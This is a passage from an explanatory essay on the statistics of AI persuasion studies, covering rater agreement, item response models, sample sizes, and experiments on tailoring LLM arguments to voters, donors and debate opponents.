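An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that two ratings of the same text differ as much as two ratings drawn at random from the whole data set. Suppose raters choose between two texts, and two ratings drawn at random would disagree half the time. If two raters comparing the same texts disagree a fifth of the time, alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6. PERSUASIVE-PAIRS has an alpha of 0.61 on its six-point scale, where large disagreements count more than small ones. Pauli and colleagues call this a good level of consensus.

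An alpha of 0.6 can come from very different audiences. In the two-choice example, every rater might share the same taste and slip at random about once in nine choices. Or the raters might form two equal camps that agree on three fifths of the pairs and always choose opposite texts on the rest. Two raters disagree a fifth of the time in both cases, but an audience model would be very useful in the second and useless in the first. To tell them apart, a researcher has to keep every rater's answers and check whether the same people keep disagreeing in the same way.

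Quality checks can make this harder. Pauli and colleagues required raters to have a degree in the arts or humanities, and redid the 15.9 percent of annotations where raters failed attention questions or agreed too little with one another. These checks make sense for measuring style reliably, but a rater with unusual, consistent taste could look careless. The alpha of 0.61 describes the ratings that remained after the checks.

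The raters also had more trouble with ChangeMyView texts that a language model had been told to make more persuasive. Their majority choice matched the model's instruction no better than chance. Pauli and colleagues suspect that the forum's jargon confused both the models and the raters.

### Keeping each reader's answers

The alternative is to model each reader's response separately, as Anastassia Kornilova and colleagues do in *An Item Response Theory Framework for Persuasion*. In the simplest version, each reader has a number *r* for how easily arguments affect them, and each argument has a number *d* for how hard it is for that argument to affect readers. The probability that the argument affects the reader is σ(*r* − *d*), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5.

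This version keeps the readers separate but still assumes that they would all rank the arguments in the same order, with the lowest-*d* argument most likely to work. The second version adds a number *s* for the argument's polarity, and the probability becomes σ(*r* × *s* − *d*). Suppose one reader has *r* = 1 and another *r* = −1. An argument with *s* = 1.5 and *d* = 0 works on the first with a probability of 0.82 and on the second with a probability of 0.18. An argument with *s* = 0 and *d* = −0.5 works on both with a probability of 0.62. A campaigner would do better to send the first argument to the first reader and the second argument to the second reader.

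Kornilova and colleagues tested the simpler version on 975 *New York Times* editorials. Three liberals and three conservatives had said whether each editorial challenged their views, reinforced them or had no effect, and the model predicted whether it had any effect. Predictions based only on how often a reader usually reported an effect were 66.2 percent accurate, and adding the editorial's text raised accuracy to 75.4 percent. But challenging and reinforcing count as the same outcome, so a reader who came away angrier at the newspaper's position could count as a success.

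They used the version with polarity for debate.org and for emails asking people to take political action. This model needs many answers from each reader, so they kept only debate.org voters who had responded to at least ten debates, which left 1,131 people. It also can't place a new reader until that reader has responded to something. It puts everyone on a single line, which may suit voters who are consistently liberal or conservative, but it poorly fits someone who agrees with liberals about guns and conservatives about taxes.

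### Debates against a language model

These debate.org and ChangeMyView records date from when people wrote almost all the arguments. Shared ideology between voter and debater, the best predictor in the records, may not carry over to language models, because voters can't look up a chatbot's religion, though they may guess its politics from what it writes.

*This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama 3.1, a model Meta released in 2024, with 20 experienced human debaters. The model faced them in 100 Oxford-style debates, in which two sides argue for and against a motion. Five raters read each debate without knowing who the debaters were, chose a winner and scored both sides on 11 qualities. The model won 51.2 percent of the time and came sixth among the 21 debaters by average score. Raters tended to score it higher than the humans for clarity, confidence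 and formality, and about the same for convincingness, evidence and originality. Much stronger models had appeared by the time of publication, so the result is mostly of historical interest as a measure of what AI can do.

With 500 verdicts, 51.2 percent means 256 wins. The raters could have reached that total by being almost unanimous in every debate, with the model winning 51 debates by five votes to none, losing 48 by the same margin and losing one by four to one. They could also have reached it by splitting three to two every time, with the model winning 56 debates and losing 44. In the first case, the text nearly determines the verdict, leaving little for an audience model to explain. In the second, most of the variation is between people who read the same words.

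Belluzzo and colleagues also asked raters for their stance before and after, and found that it tended to move toward the side they had picked as the winner, whether that was the model or a human. The winning arguments may have persuaded them, but raters may also have changed their stance to match their verdict, or chosen a side they were already starting to agree with.

The choice of judges also matters. *Value-Rich, Differently Organized* used 120 current and former members of university debate teams, with an average age of 22, to evaluate AI-generated debates. Of these, 87 had experience as debate judges. Debate judges learn to put their own opinions aside, so they may agree about which side argued better while the public, reading the same debate, divides along political lines.

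## Experiments comparing how groups respond

Visitors to debate.org chose which debates to read, so a gap between two groups of voters could come from differences between the debates they read. In a randomized experiment, researchers randomly assign the arguments people see. If one AI system addresses both supporters and opponents of a policy, or both men and women, they can calculate the difference between its average effects on the two groups. But they can't randomly assign people to the groups. If an argument moves women more than men, the cause may be a difference in income, interest in politics, or starting position on the opinion scale.

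### Three readers per argument

In 2024, Anthropic set out to extend two earlier studies that had each covered six issues or statements. It chose 28 topics, such as ethical guidelines for space exploration, with two opposing claims on each. For each of the 56 claims, three people and five language models wrote arguments of about 250 words. Each model wrote four arguments per claim, each under a different instruction: to make a compelling case, to write like an expert persuader, to reason logically, or to make up facts and sources if that helped. Each argument had three readers, who rated their agreement with the claim from 1 to 7 before and after reading.

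Within each size class, each new generation of models was more persuasive than the last. The most persuasive model, Claude 3 Opus, did not differ significantly from the human writers. Arguments were most persuasive overall when the models were allowed to invent facts. Most readers' ratings rose by one point or didn't change. All of these models are now long out of date, but the study's design still illustrates that average effects don't show how responses differ between groups.

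The total is 1,288 arguments and 3,864 readings, or three per argument. Since 3,832 people took part, most of them probably read just one argument. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 1 point, the average change across three readers has a standard error of almost 0.6 points, which is large when most people move by one point or less. If half the readers are protection-first and half choice-first, all three readers will come from the same group for about a quarter of the arguments, making it impossible to compare the groups on those arguments.

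Pooling the arguments would solve the problem of noise, because 3,800 people are enough for a rough comparison of how far two groups move on average. Anthropic published one such comparison, which split people by their initial support for the claim. Because it combines all the human and AI arguments, it can't show whether an argument that worked on skeptics failed with supporters. Anthropic says that prior beliefs, values, personality and cognitive style affect whether a person finds an argument convincing, but its results include none of these. It also deliberately avoided polarized topics, where groups would probably differ most.

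### How many people a comparison needs

Suppose raters' answers on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, and an experiment shows an argument to 1,000 people and something irrelevant to another 1,000. The standard error of the average effect is

25 × √(1/1000 + 1/1000) ≈ 1.1 points.

If we split everyone into two equal groups, each group's effect is estimated from 500 treated people and 500 controls, so its standard error is about 1.6. The difference between the two effects has a standard error of √(1.6² + 1.6²) ≈ 2.2.

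To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5 percent threshold, researchers need a standard error no larger than the difference divided by 2.8. For a difference of 2 points, that is about 0.71 points. With *N* people the standard error is 100/√*N*, so they need 19,600 people (140²). If one group makes up a tenth of the sample, they need about 54,000.

An experiment needs far more people to detect a difference between groups than to detect an average effect. It needs 1,225 people to detect an average effect of 4 points. If that average combines an effect of 5 points in one group and 3 in the other, detecting the difference takes sixteen times as many.

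Smaller studies tend to miss such differences, and when they find one they exaggerate it. With 2,000 people and a true difference of 2 points, only an estimate beyond about 4.4 points counts as significant. Researchers would get an estimate that large about one time in seven, and it would be at least twice the true difference.

Testing many groups makes this worse. If researchers split people in 14 ways on each of ten issues, they run 140 tests and should expect seven false alarms if no real differences exist. Hackenburg and colleagues limited false alarms with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and gives each its own limit. With 14 tests, the smallest has to fall below 0.05/14 ≈ 0.0036, the next below twice that, and so on. Researchers report every difference up to the last one that meets its limit, and on average no more than 5 percent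 of what they report should be false alarms.

### Coppock's prediction

In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), the political scientist Alexander Coppock argues that when different groups receive the same information, they move in the same direction and by similar amounts. If support for a policy averages 70 among Democrats and 30 among Republicans, a good argument might raise it to 74 and 34. The gap between the parties would still be 40 points, which can make it look as though the argument persuaded no one.

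The rival view is that people protect their side by accepting information that suits it and explaining away the rest. On this view, an argument may even push opponents further away, and a campaigner would need to know a great deal about each audience. If Coppock is right, the campaigner needs to know little beyond the average effect, and arguments like A and B in the earlier table, which gain 10 points with one kind of reader and lose 2 with the other, should be rare.

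It is fairly easy to check whether groups move in the same direction, since a group that moved the opposite way would stand out, but much harder to check whether they move by similar amounts, for the reasons just given.

### Three elections

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had AI systems campaign for one of the two leading candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, participants exchanged three rounds of messages with a model instructed to stay respectful and factual and to tailor its arguments to their stated preferences. Before and after the conversation, participants rated their preference between the candidates on a scale from 0 (Harris, Carney or Trzaskowski) to 100 (Trump, Poilievre or Nawrocki).

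The main estimate is the gap between people who talked to one side's AI and those who talked to the other side's. The last column shows how much wider the gap was for people whose first answer was one standard deviation closer to 100. Brackets show 95 percent confidence intervals. The Canadian and Polish figures are for the standard prompt.

| Country | Participants | Gap in points | Change in gap by initial preference |
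|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,306 | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) | 0.8 (0.0 to 1.5) |
| Canada | 1,530 | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) | 1.1 (−1.5 to 3.7) |
| Poland | 2,118 | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) | 2.1 (−1.3 to 5.6) |

In the United States, the gap was about 2.1 points for people one standard deviation toward Harris and 3.7 points for people one standard deviation toward Trump. Both groups moved in the direction of the AI's arguments, as Coppock would expect, but the Trump-leaning group moved nearly twice as much. The difference between the groups is barely statistically significant.

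In Canada and Poland, people's initial preference made no significant difference to how far they moved, but the intervals are so wide that this is only weak evidence of equal effects. The average effect in Canada was 10 points, and the true difference between people one standard deviation above and below the average initial preference could be anything from 3 points in one direction to 7 in the other. One side could therefore have moved twice as far as the other without the experiment detecting it.

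The American experiment was much more precise, because adjusting for people's first answers removed most of the noise. The standard deviation of their final answers was about 43 points, but it fell to about 11 after accounting for the first answer and the type of conversation. Even so, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 2.5 points or more between two equal-sized groups, and the whole effect was 2.9 points.

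The gap also combines two movements, one toward each candidate. If one candidate's supporters start at 95, and their own side's AI raises them to 96 while the rival's AI lowers them to 88, the gap is 8 points, 7 of which come from the rival's AI. Lin and colleagues found that the AI changed preferences mostly among people who opposed its candidate. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), an AFP report, says that Trump supporters moved almost 4 points toward Harris and that opposition supporters in Canada and Poland moved up to 10. David Rand, a senior author, told AFP that this contradicts the view that people ignore facts that conflict with their partisan commitments.

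Supporters had little room to move further toward their own candidate, and the same limit affects turnout. People said they were more likely to vote when the AI argued for their own candidate than when it argued for the rival, by 2.2 points among Trump supporters and 2.1 among Harris supporters. But at least half of each group had started out 100 percent certain they would vote, and which candidate the AI supported made little difference to their answers. Among those who had started lower, the differences were 4.0 and 5.2 points, respectively. An analyst who ignored this limit could easily have concluded that committed voters resist persuasion.

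In Massachusetts, Lin and colleagues tested AI persuasion on a ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. Compared with a control group, the AI raised support by 14.8 points among strong opponents and lowered it by 5.6 among strong supporters, so both groups moved toward the opposing view. The opponents' larger shift doesn't refute the claim that groups move by similar amounts, because the study had only 99 strong opponents and the 9-point difference, with a standard error of almost 5, just misses significance. The groups also heard opposite arguments, and the case for legalization may have been stronger.

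### Letting software find the groups

Lin and colleagues also used a causal forest to search for groups they hadn't named in advance. A causal forest is a large collection of decision trees, each built to split people so that the effect differs as much as possible between the branches. The researchers gave it 19 facts about each Canadian and 18 about each Pole, then estimated the effects on people whose data they hadn't used to build the trees.

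The Canadian forest ranked general trust in AI as the most useful variable, and people who trusted AI more changed their views more. The Polish forest ranked age first, and older people changed their views less. Both results are plausible, but a forest ranks some variable first even if no real differences exist, and the top variable differed between the two countries. The Canadian forest was also trained and tested on only the 766 people who received the standard prompt. Lin and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, and each result needs to be tested on new people before anyone builds an audience model around it.

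When the researchers told the AI to avoid facts and evidence, the gap fell from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. None of the listeners' traits produced a difference that large with comparable certainty.

The statistically clearest group difference in the study is between countries. Chance can't explain the 7-point gap between the United States and the other two countries, Canada and Poland, but nationality may not be the cause, because the candidates, the dates and the stage of the campaign also differed. Most Americans had also had years to form an opinion of Trump, and their first answers predicted their last ones far better than the Canadians' or Poles' did.

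### Who is easier for AI than for people

Hackenburg and colleagues used a larger sample of 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants across four experiments. In the first three, AI systems and people tried to persuade British adults on policy issues by text. The human persuaders included random crowd workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, four of them world champions. Compared with a neutral chat, the debaters shifted agreement by 8.3 points, while the AI averaged 13.9 over the first two experiments. After coaching, the debaters shifted agreement by 9.7 points.

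The researchers compared the AI's lead over human persuaders across 49 overlapping categories of recipients, based on 14 variables they had named in advance. The AI had a significant lead in 45 of them, by between 3.3 and 9.0 points. Much of that variation could be sampling error, since 49 separate estimates with a standard error of 1 point each would typically span 4 or 5 points even if the true lead were the same everywhere. The lead varied just as much between the ten issues, from 3.0 to 9.6 points.

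Of the 14 variables, only prior agreement and knowledge of the issue made a detectable difference to the AI's lead after correction for multiple tests. The AI led by 8.7 points among people at the 25th percentile of prior agreement and by 3.7 points among those at the 75th, who had less room to increase their agreement. It led by 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and by 5.4 points among those who knew more.

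This is weaker support for Coppock than it looks, because the AI can have the same lead over humans in two groups while persuading one group much more than the other. Suppose the AI moves one group by 16 points and another by 10, while humans move the same groups by 9 and 3. The AI leads by 7 points in both, even though the first group is much easier to persuade. To test Coppock's claim directly, researchers would have to compare people who read the AI's arguments with controls from the same group.

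Among people who initially opposed the position they were about to hear, 48 percent of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to a human, depending on the kind of persuader.

### The same movement for different reasons

Groups can change their opinions by the same amount without responding to the same arguments. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across 13 kinds of persuader, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in average persuasive effect.

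One explanation they suggest is that each extra claim persuades people a little more. Another is that a longer list is more likely to include the argument that a particular person finds convincing. If the second is right, a protection-first reader and a choice-first reader could each gain 10 points from the same conversation, one because of the point about vulnerable teenagers and the other because of the point about products that are hard to quit. The average effect would be the same for both groups, but an audience model could still predict which sentence persuaded each reader.

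The election experiments have a similar weakness, because the AI tailored its arguments to each person. They show that a persuader who adapts can change views on both sides. This is a weaker claim than Coppock's, which is about people who receive the same information.

In a direct test, researchers would show the same set of, say, 50 written arguments to large samples of two groups and measure each argument's effect in each group. If persuasion is parallel, the arguments that do best in one group should also do best in the other, and a campaigner could use the same ones for everybody. If researchers don't ask people's opinions beforehand, detecting a 2-point difference between the groups takes 19,600 people per argument, or close to a million for all 50. For comparison, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which describes its dataset as the largest of its kind, covers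 just over 91,000 conversations. Researchers could use far fewer people by asking for opinions beforehand to reduce noise, sharing one control group between arguments, and estimating how strongly the two groups' effects correlate instead of measuring each effect precisely.

### Phone calls to men and women

In May and June 2025, Ethan Busby and colleagues at Brigham Young University and Purdue University recruited about 4,300 US adults for a study conducted by phone. They sorted participants by gender and party, then randomly assigned half to discuss defense spending and half to discuss aid to the poor. Dolan (2026), in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive*, reports that women were generally more willing than men to change their views, and that views shifted on both topics, but more on defense than on aid.

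The researchers randomized whether the caller's voice was male or female, so they could measure its effect on persuasion. Overall, it made no meaningful difference. They couldn't randomize the listener's gender, and Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a Russian newspaper's account, reports that they treat women's greater openness as an association and don't claim that gender causes it.

The study's design allows at least one other explanation for the gap between men and women. According to Век, the AI asked for each person's position and then argued for the opposite one. If more men than women in the sample favored defense spending, more men heard the case for cutting it, and the gap could partly reflect a difference in how persuasive the two arguments were. Comparing men and women who started from the same position would remove most of this problem. As it stands, the finding is consistent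 with Coppock's claim about the direction of persuasion, since both men and women could be persuaded, but is mild evidence against his claim about the amounts.

The team's summary, *The Sound of Persuasion*, gives more weight to a different result: female voices were less persuasive when they took positions that clash with gender stereotypes, but male voices weren't. Dividing 4,300 people by voice, topic and side leaves about 540 in each group, which is few for such a fine comparison. The summary describes the loss as small and the finding as exploratory, needing further testing.

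### Differences between studies and between people

Reviews of AI persuasion often report that results vary a lot, which doesn't by itself show that audiences differ. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* combines 12 comparisons between AI and human persuaders from seven studies, with 17,422 participants. The average difference, in standard deviations, is *g* = 0.02, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. The newest model in those studies was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and this apparent tie is out of date because Hackenburg and colleagues found a much larger lead for AI.

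The meta-analysis also gives an *I*² of 76 percent, which is the share of the variation between the 12 results that goes beyond what chance would produce in samples of their size. Each study enters the analysis as a single average, so *I*² does not measure how much participants within a study differed.

*I*² is a poor guide to how much people differ in their responses, as two invented cases show. In the first, half the readers in every study are protection-first and half are choice-first. The argument moves protection-first readers by +10 points and choice-first readers by −2, so the average effect is 4 points in every study and *I*² is zero despite the difference between groups. In the second, everyone in one study moves by 1 point and everyone in another moves by 7 because the second study used a better model. *I*² is high, even though everyone who read the same model's argument responded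 identically.

The seven studies differed in ways unrelated to the audience. Some used GPT-3 and others Claude, some used a single message and others a conversation, and the subjects ranged from vaccination to quiz questions. Neither the model, the format nor the subject explained the variation significantly on its own. Together they accounted for 82 percent of it, but the researchers warn of overfitting. A formula with six adjustable numbers will fit 12 results well almost whatever they are, and this one also implies that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were more persuasive relative to humans than GPT-4, which is hard to believe.

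To compare how different kinds of people respond, a meta-analysis would need each participant's answers and traits from every study. Researchers could then test whether, for example, older people changed their views less than younger people within each experiment, where everyone faced the same kind of persuader. Pooling individual data would also help with sample size, since few single experiments have close to 19,600 participants.

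### From paid participants to everyone else

Participants in all seven of those studies came from online panels such as Prolific and Mechanical Turk. Vanguard reports that Lin and colleagues also recruited on gig-work platforms and told people they would be talking to an AI. Nature Asia (2025) adds that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, and concludes that the effects may not carry over to real politics. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, make the broader criticism that most experiments study what happens once people have to engage with the AI, and leave aside whether people consider such outreach legitimate.

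Hackenburg and colleagues have some evidence against the charge that paid participants just say what researchers want to hear. They contacted people again five to ten months later, and 2,782 gave their opinions a second time. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Politeness to a researcher is an unlikely explanation for the remaining effect, since people have little reason to stay polite for that long. In the fourth experiment, participants could give away part of a £1 bonus. Those who had talked to the AI gave Save the Children 21 pence more than a control group did, while professional canvassers raised donations by 7 pence.

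These results make it likely that the immediate effect was at least partly real, but also show that most of it fades. They don't settle whether other people would respond the same way, because everyone in the follow-up had agreed to an online conversation with a stranger, which lasted a median of 14 minutes in the first experiment. People who distrust AI are probably less likely to sign up, and the Canadian forest tentatively suggests that they are also harder for AI to persuade.

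Outside a study, most people don't engage with attempts to persuade them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that turning persuasive ability into real influence may be harder than the experiments suggest, and campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections give an idea of why. In CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, a partner at a Democratic consulting firm says the firm has sent over 3 million text messages, which led to over 35,000 conversations, or about 12 per 1,000 messages. If each conversation moved a voter by 10 points, the average effect would be about a tenth of a point per message.

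Differences in engagement could also create group differences that the experiments remove by design. Suppose a campaign's AI moves both young and old voters by 8 points when they talk to it, but 10 percent of young voters reply to its texts and only 2 percent of old voters do. The average effect would be 0.8 points among all the young voters it texts and 0.16 among the old, a fivefold difference, even though Coppock's thesis would hold for everyone who read the arguments. Predicting who will reply would therefore help this campaign more than predicting who will agree.

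To measure the combined effect, a campaign could have its AI text a random group of voters, then survey both the voters it texted, including those who never replied, and those it didn't. But people who ignore a campaign's texts probably ignore surveys too. American turnout records avoid this problem because they show who voted, whether or not they replied, but they don't show who people voted for.

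## Experiments that tailor the argument to the recipient

If an audience model is right, an argument tailored to a person should change that person's view more than a generic argument or one tailored to somebody else. Language models have made this easy to test. In a single survey, a researcher can ask participants for facts about themselves, have a language model write an argument for someone who fits that description, and show them the result.

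### Why some participants get someone else's argument

A tailored argument may persuade its recipient more than a generic one because it is better for any reader, so comparing the two isn't enough to show that tailoring matters. A model told to write for a 60-year-old nurse may choose more concrete examples than one told to write for nobody in particular, and concrete examples may persuade people of any age or job.

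Researchers can rule this out with a mismatched control, which the tuition-fee chatbot experiment lacked. Some participants read an argument that the model tailored to a different profile. The matched and mismatched arguments come from the same instructions, so any difference between their effects should come from the fit. The gain from tailoring then splits into two parts:

matched − generic = (matched − mismatched) + (mismatched − generic)

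The first bracket measures fit. The second measures how writing for a specific person changes the text's effect on people it wasn't written for.

In the earlier example about AI companions, argument D moved protection-first raters by 9 points and choice-first raters by 5, while E moved them by 6 and 2. Suppose a model wrote D for the first group and E for the second. Matched raters, who read the argument written for their own group, would move by (9 + 2)/2 = 5.5 points on average. Mismatched raters, who read the other group's argument, would move by the same amount, (5 + 6)/2 = 5.5. If a generic argument moved everyone by 4 points, tailoring would seem to add 1.5 points, even though matching arguments to groups had no effect. With arguments A and B, matched raters would gain 10 points and mismatched raters would lose 2, so matching would make a difference of 12 points.

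The mismatched control can't replace the generic one, because an argument meant for somebody else may put people off. Matched arguments would then beat mismatched ones without beating generic ones. That result would support the audience model, but a campaigner could do just as well by sending everyone the generic argument.

### Age, party and religion

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested all three kinds of argument on 8,587 Americans. Participants reported ten facts about themselves, including age, occupation, religion and party. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, then wrote an argument of about 200 words using one to nine of these facts. The researchers told it to suit the arguments, tone and style to the person without revealing that it knew anything about them. The table shows by how many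 points each kind of argument raised support, compared with a control group that read nothing.

| Issue | Matched | Mismatched | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 4.2 | 11.9 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Weighted average | 4.8 | 3.1 | 6.2 |

On average, the matched arguments did 1.4 points worse than the generic ones. Writing for a profile lowered persuasiveness by 3.1 points, and matching that profile to the recipient raised it by 1.7. Only the 3.1-point loss is statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show whether matching helped. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the most persuasive case for a policy may depend on features of the issue that appeal to nearly everyone. A model writing for a retiree might leave out some of those features to make room for a point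 about pensions.

The effect of matching also varied widely by issue. Matched arguments beat mismatched ones by 4.7 points on NATO, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance, but matching made no difference on privacy. Support for renewable energy was already so high that no argument could raise it much.

Each additional fact given to GPT-4 raised the effect by only 0.13 points, which was not statistically significant, and no single fact was more useful than the others. People aged 46 or older responded more to the tailored arguments than younger people did, but the other five ways of dividing the participants showed no significant differences.

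These results depend on both the audience model and how GPT-4 used it. GPT-4 may have had a poor idea of what people with a given profile believe, or may have written for a stereotype. Participants hardly noticed the tailoring. Those who read a matched argument were only about 4 percentage points more likely to say it would work best on someone "somewhat similar" to themselves. A writer who knew these people better might have used the same ten facts more effectively.

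In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (2025), Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues tailored messages to party alone. GPT-4 adopted the language and beliefs of a partisan Democrat or Republican, without naming the party, and argued for or against vaccine mandates, deportations, and the claim that US elections are rigged. The 4,955 participants included almost equal numbers from each party, and members of both parties read each message.

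Overall, messages in the voice of the reader's own party beat those in the other party's voice by 1.7 points when they argued for a statement and by 0.6 points when they argued against it. Compared with messages in no party's voice, they did 1.2 points better in one direction and 1.3 points worse in the other. None of these differences was statistically significant.

Party mattered in two of the six cases. The right-wing voice added 4.3 points to the argument that elections are rigged and 3.7 to the argument against vaccine mandates, and both results remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Americans usually associate both positions with the right. A Democrat might believe that elections are rigged because of voter suppression and a Republican because of illegal voting, so the two versions may have relied on quite different premises. But GPT-4 wrote only three messages for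 each combination of role and position, and readers correctly identified the role's party only 46 percent of the time.

### Ten cents for charity

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) measured donations as well as opinions. Each participant saw six posts of up to 280 characters, each for a different cancer charity, and could divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. People wrote three of the posts, and GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from 2025, wrote the other three. Each set of three had one generic post, one suited to the participant's age, sex, politics and religiosity, and one suited to a contrasting profile. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man might see a post meant for a young, secular, left-leaning woman.

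In the first experiment, with 658 people, matched posts raised no more money than generic ones, while mismatched posts raised less. In the second, with 642 people, matched posts received 13.7 percent of the bonus, generic posts 11.1 percent and mismatched posts 11.0 percent. The difference between matched and generic posts was statistically significant and amounted to about a quarter of a cent.

The second experiment reused GPT-4.5's posts from the first, so the new gain can't come from better AI tailoring. It may come from chance or from the new human writers, who wrote for people like themselves and could win $10 for the most effective posts. Participants in the second experiment rated GPT-4.5's generic posts 4.94 for persuasiveness on a seven-point scale, its matched posts 4.93 and its mismatched posts 4.55. Matching posts to readers therefore didn't raise the ratings above those of generic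 posts, though a bad fit clearly lowered them.

A bad fit was probably easy to notice because the posts appeared together on one page and the instructions didn't forbid writers to mention the intended audience, whereas Hackenburg and Margetts had told GPT-4 not to. Because everyone saw all six kinds of post, the experiments also can't show whether tailoring increases total giving or only moves money from one charity to another.

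### GPT-4 as a debating opponent

Tailoring appeared to work much better in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), in which Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 Americans debate either GPT-4 or another person for ten minutes. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a topic, such as school uniforms, and a side to defend. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

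The table shows the change in the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent's side, compared with debating a person who had no personal facts about the participant.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal facts | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without them | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Person with personal facts | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

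An 81.2 percent increase in the odds would turn a 50 percent chance into a 64 percent chance. But that increase combines GPT-4's general advantage over human debaters with any benefit from the personal facts. To isolate that benefit, we can divide GPT-4's odds ratio with the facts (1.812) by its odds ratio without them (1.219), which gives about 1.49, or an increase in the odds of about 49 percent.

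Salvi and colleagues originally reported that this difference was significant (*p* = 0.04) and wrote that tailored GPT-4 "strongly outperforms" the untailored version. In a September 2026 *Author Correction*, they used the right comparison group and got a *p* of 0.07, with a confidence interval from −2.9 to +127.6 percent. They now say they can't conclude from this comparison that the personal facts helped. The change in *p* is small, and the evidence would have been weak either way.

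The corrected paper still says that GPT-4 made better use of personal information than people did. Showing this requires evidence that the information helped GPT-4 more than it helped the human debaters. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives that difference a *p* of about 0.05, on the edge of significance. The human debaters also had to read and apply the profile during a timed debate.

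Salvi and colleagues' experiment had no mismatched control, in which participants receive arguments tailored to someone else. Even a significant result therefore couldn't have shown that the arguments worked because they fit the recipient. The researchers found no meaningful difference in style between GPT-4's tailored and untailored texts, and suspect that GPT-4 raised different points when tailoring. If so, a mismatched control would show whether those points suited the particular participant or were better in general.

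In most conditions, participants tended to become more attached to the side they had to defend. Someone who spends ten minutes arguing for school uniforms may talk themselves into liking them. The only exception was when the opponent was GPT-4 with personal facts about the participant. GPT-4 may therefore have succeeded partly by limiting how far people persuaded themselves, which matters less when they only read an argument.

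### Personality and moral values

Psychological traits might be more useful for tailoring an argument than age or party. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports that messages ChatGPT matched to people's psychological profiles had significantly more influence than unmatched ones. Its four studies contained seven sub-studies with 1,788 people in total. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion about political ads tailored to personality. *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* suggests this may be because a message that fits someone's traits seems more relevant and leads them to relate it to themselves.

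Teeny and Matz argued in a letter that Hackenburg and Margetts's null result was unsurprising, because they had used simple demographics and GPT-4 hadn't tailored its messages enough. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts accept the point about tailoring. They reject the one about demographics because traits such as party, race and age strongly shape political attitudes, and because campaigns have this information about voters. They add that their experiment directly measured attitude change in a large sample, unlike several of the studies the letter cites, including those by Matz and Simchon.

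What an experiment finds can depend on which outcome it measures. *Sensed but Not Told* describes experiments that varied a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality while it asked for charitable donations. These changes affected trust and empathy but did not consistently affect how much people gave. The results leave open whether recipients' personalities help predict belief change. A fairer comparison would give a model either demographics or personality scores for the same people and measure their beliefs in the same way.

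Tailoring an argument to the recipient's values is closer to what Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca had in mind. In the United States, the psychologists Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer studied moral reframing, which means arguing for a policy in terms of values the audience already holds, as the councillor's revised argument to the shopkeepers did. Someone might defend pollution controls to conservatives by talking about keeping the country's land pure, and to liberals by talking about harm to the vulnerable. According to Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, this research shows that reframing can make an argument more persuasive across party lines.

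In *The Moral Debater* (2022), Milad Alshomary and colleagues built a system that automatically generates arguments focused on chosen moral values. They asked liberals and conservatives to judge how effective the arguments were, and found signs that moral framing had more effect when an argument challenged what people already believed. These judgments may not match how much the arguments changed people's beliefs.

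In a much larger test, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, models told to appeal to the listener's core moral values were significantly less persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. This is evidence against using moral reframing as a general instruction. But the instruction didn't include the listener's ranking of values, so the models may have appealed to the wrong ones. The result therefore doesn't show whether that ranking can predict how a listener will respond to an argument.

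### Answering a person's own reasons

A person's stated reasons are probably the most direct guide to what might change their mind. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had an AI argue with 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories, responding to the evidence each believer had given. According to a summary by Caffier and colleagues, the conversations reduced belief by about 20 percent, and the effect lasted two months.

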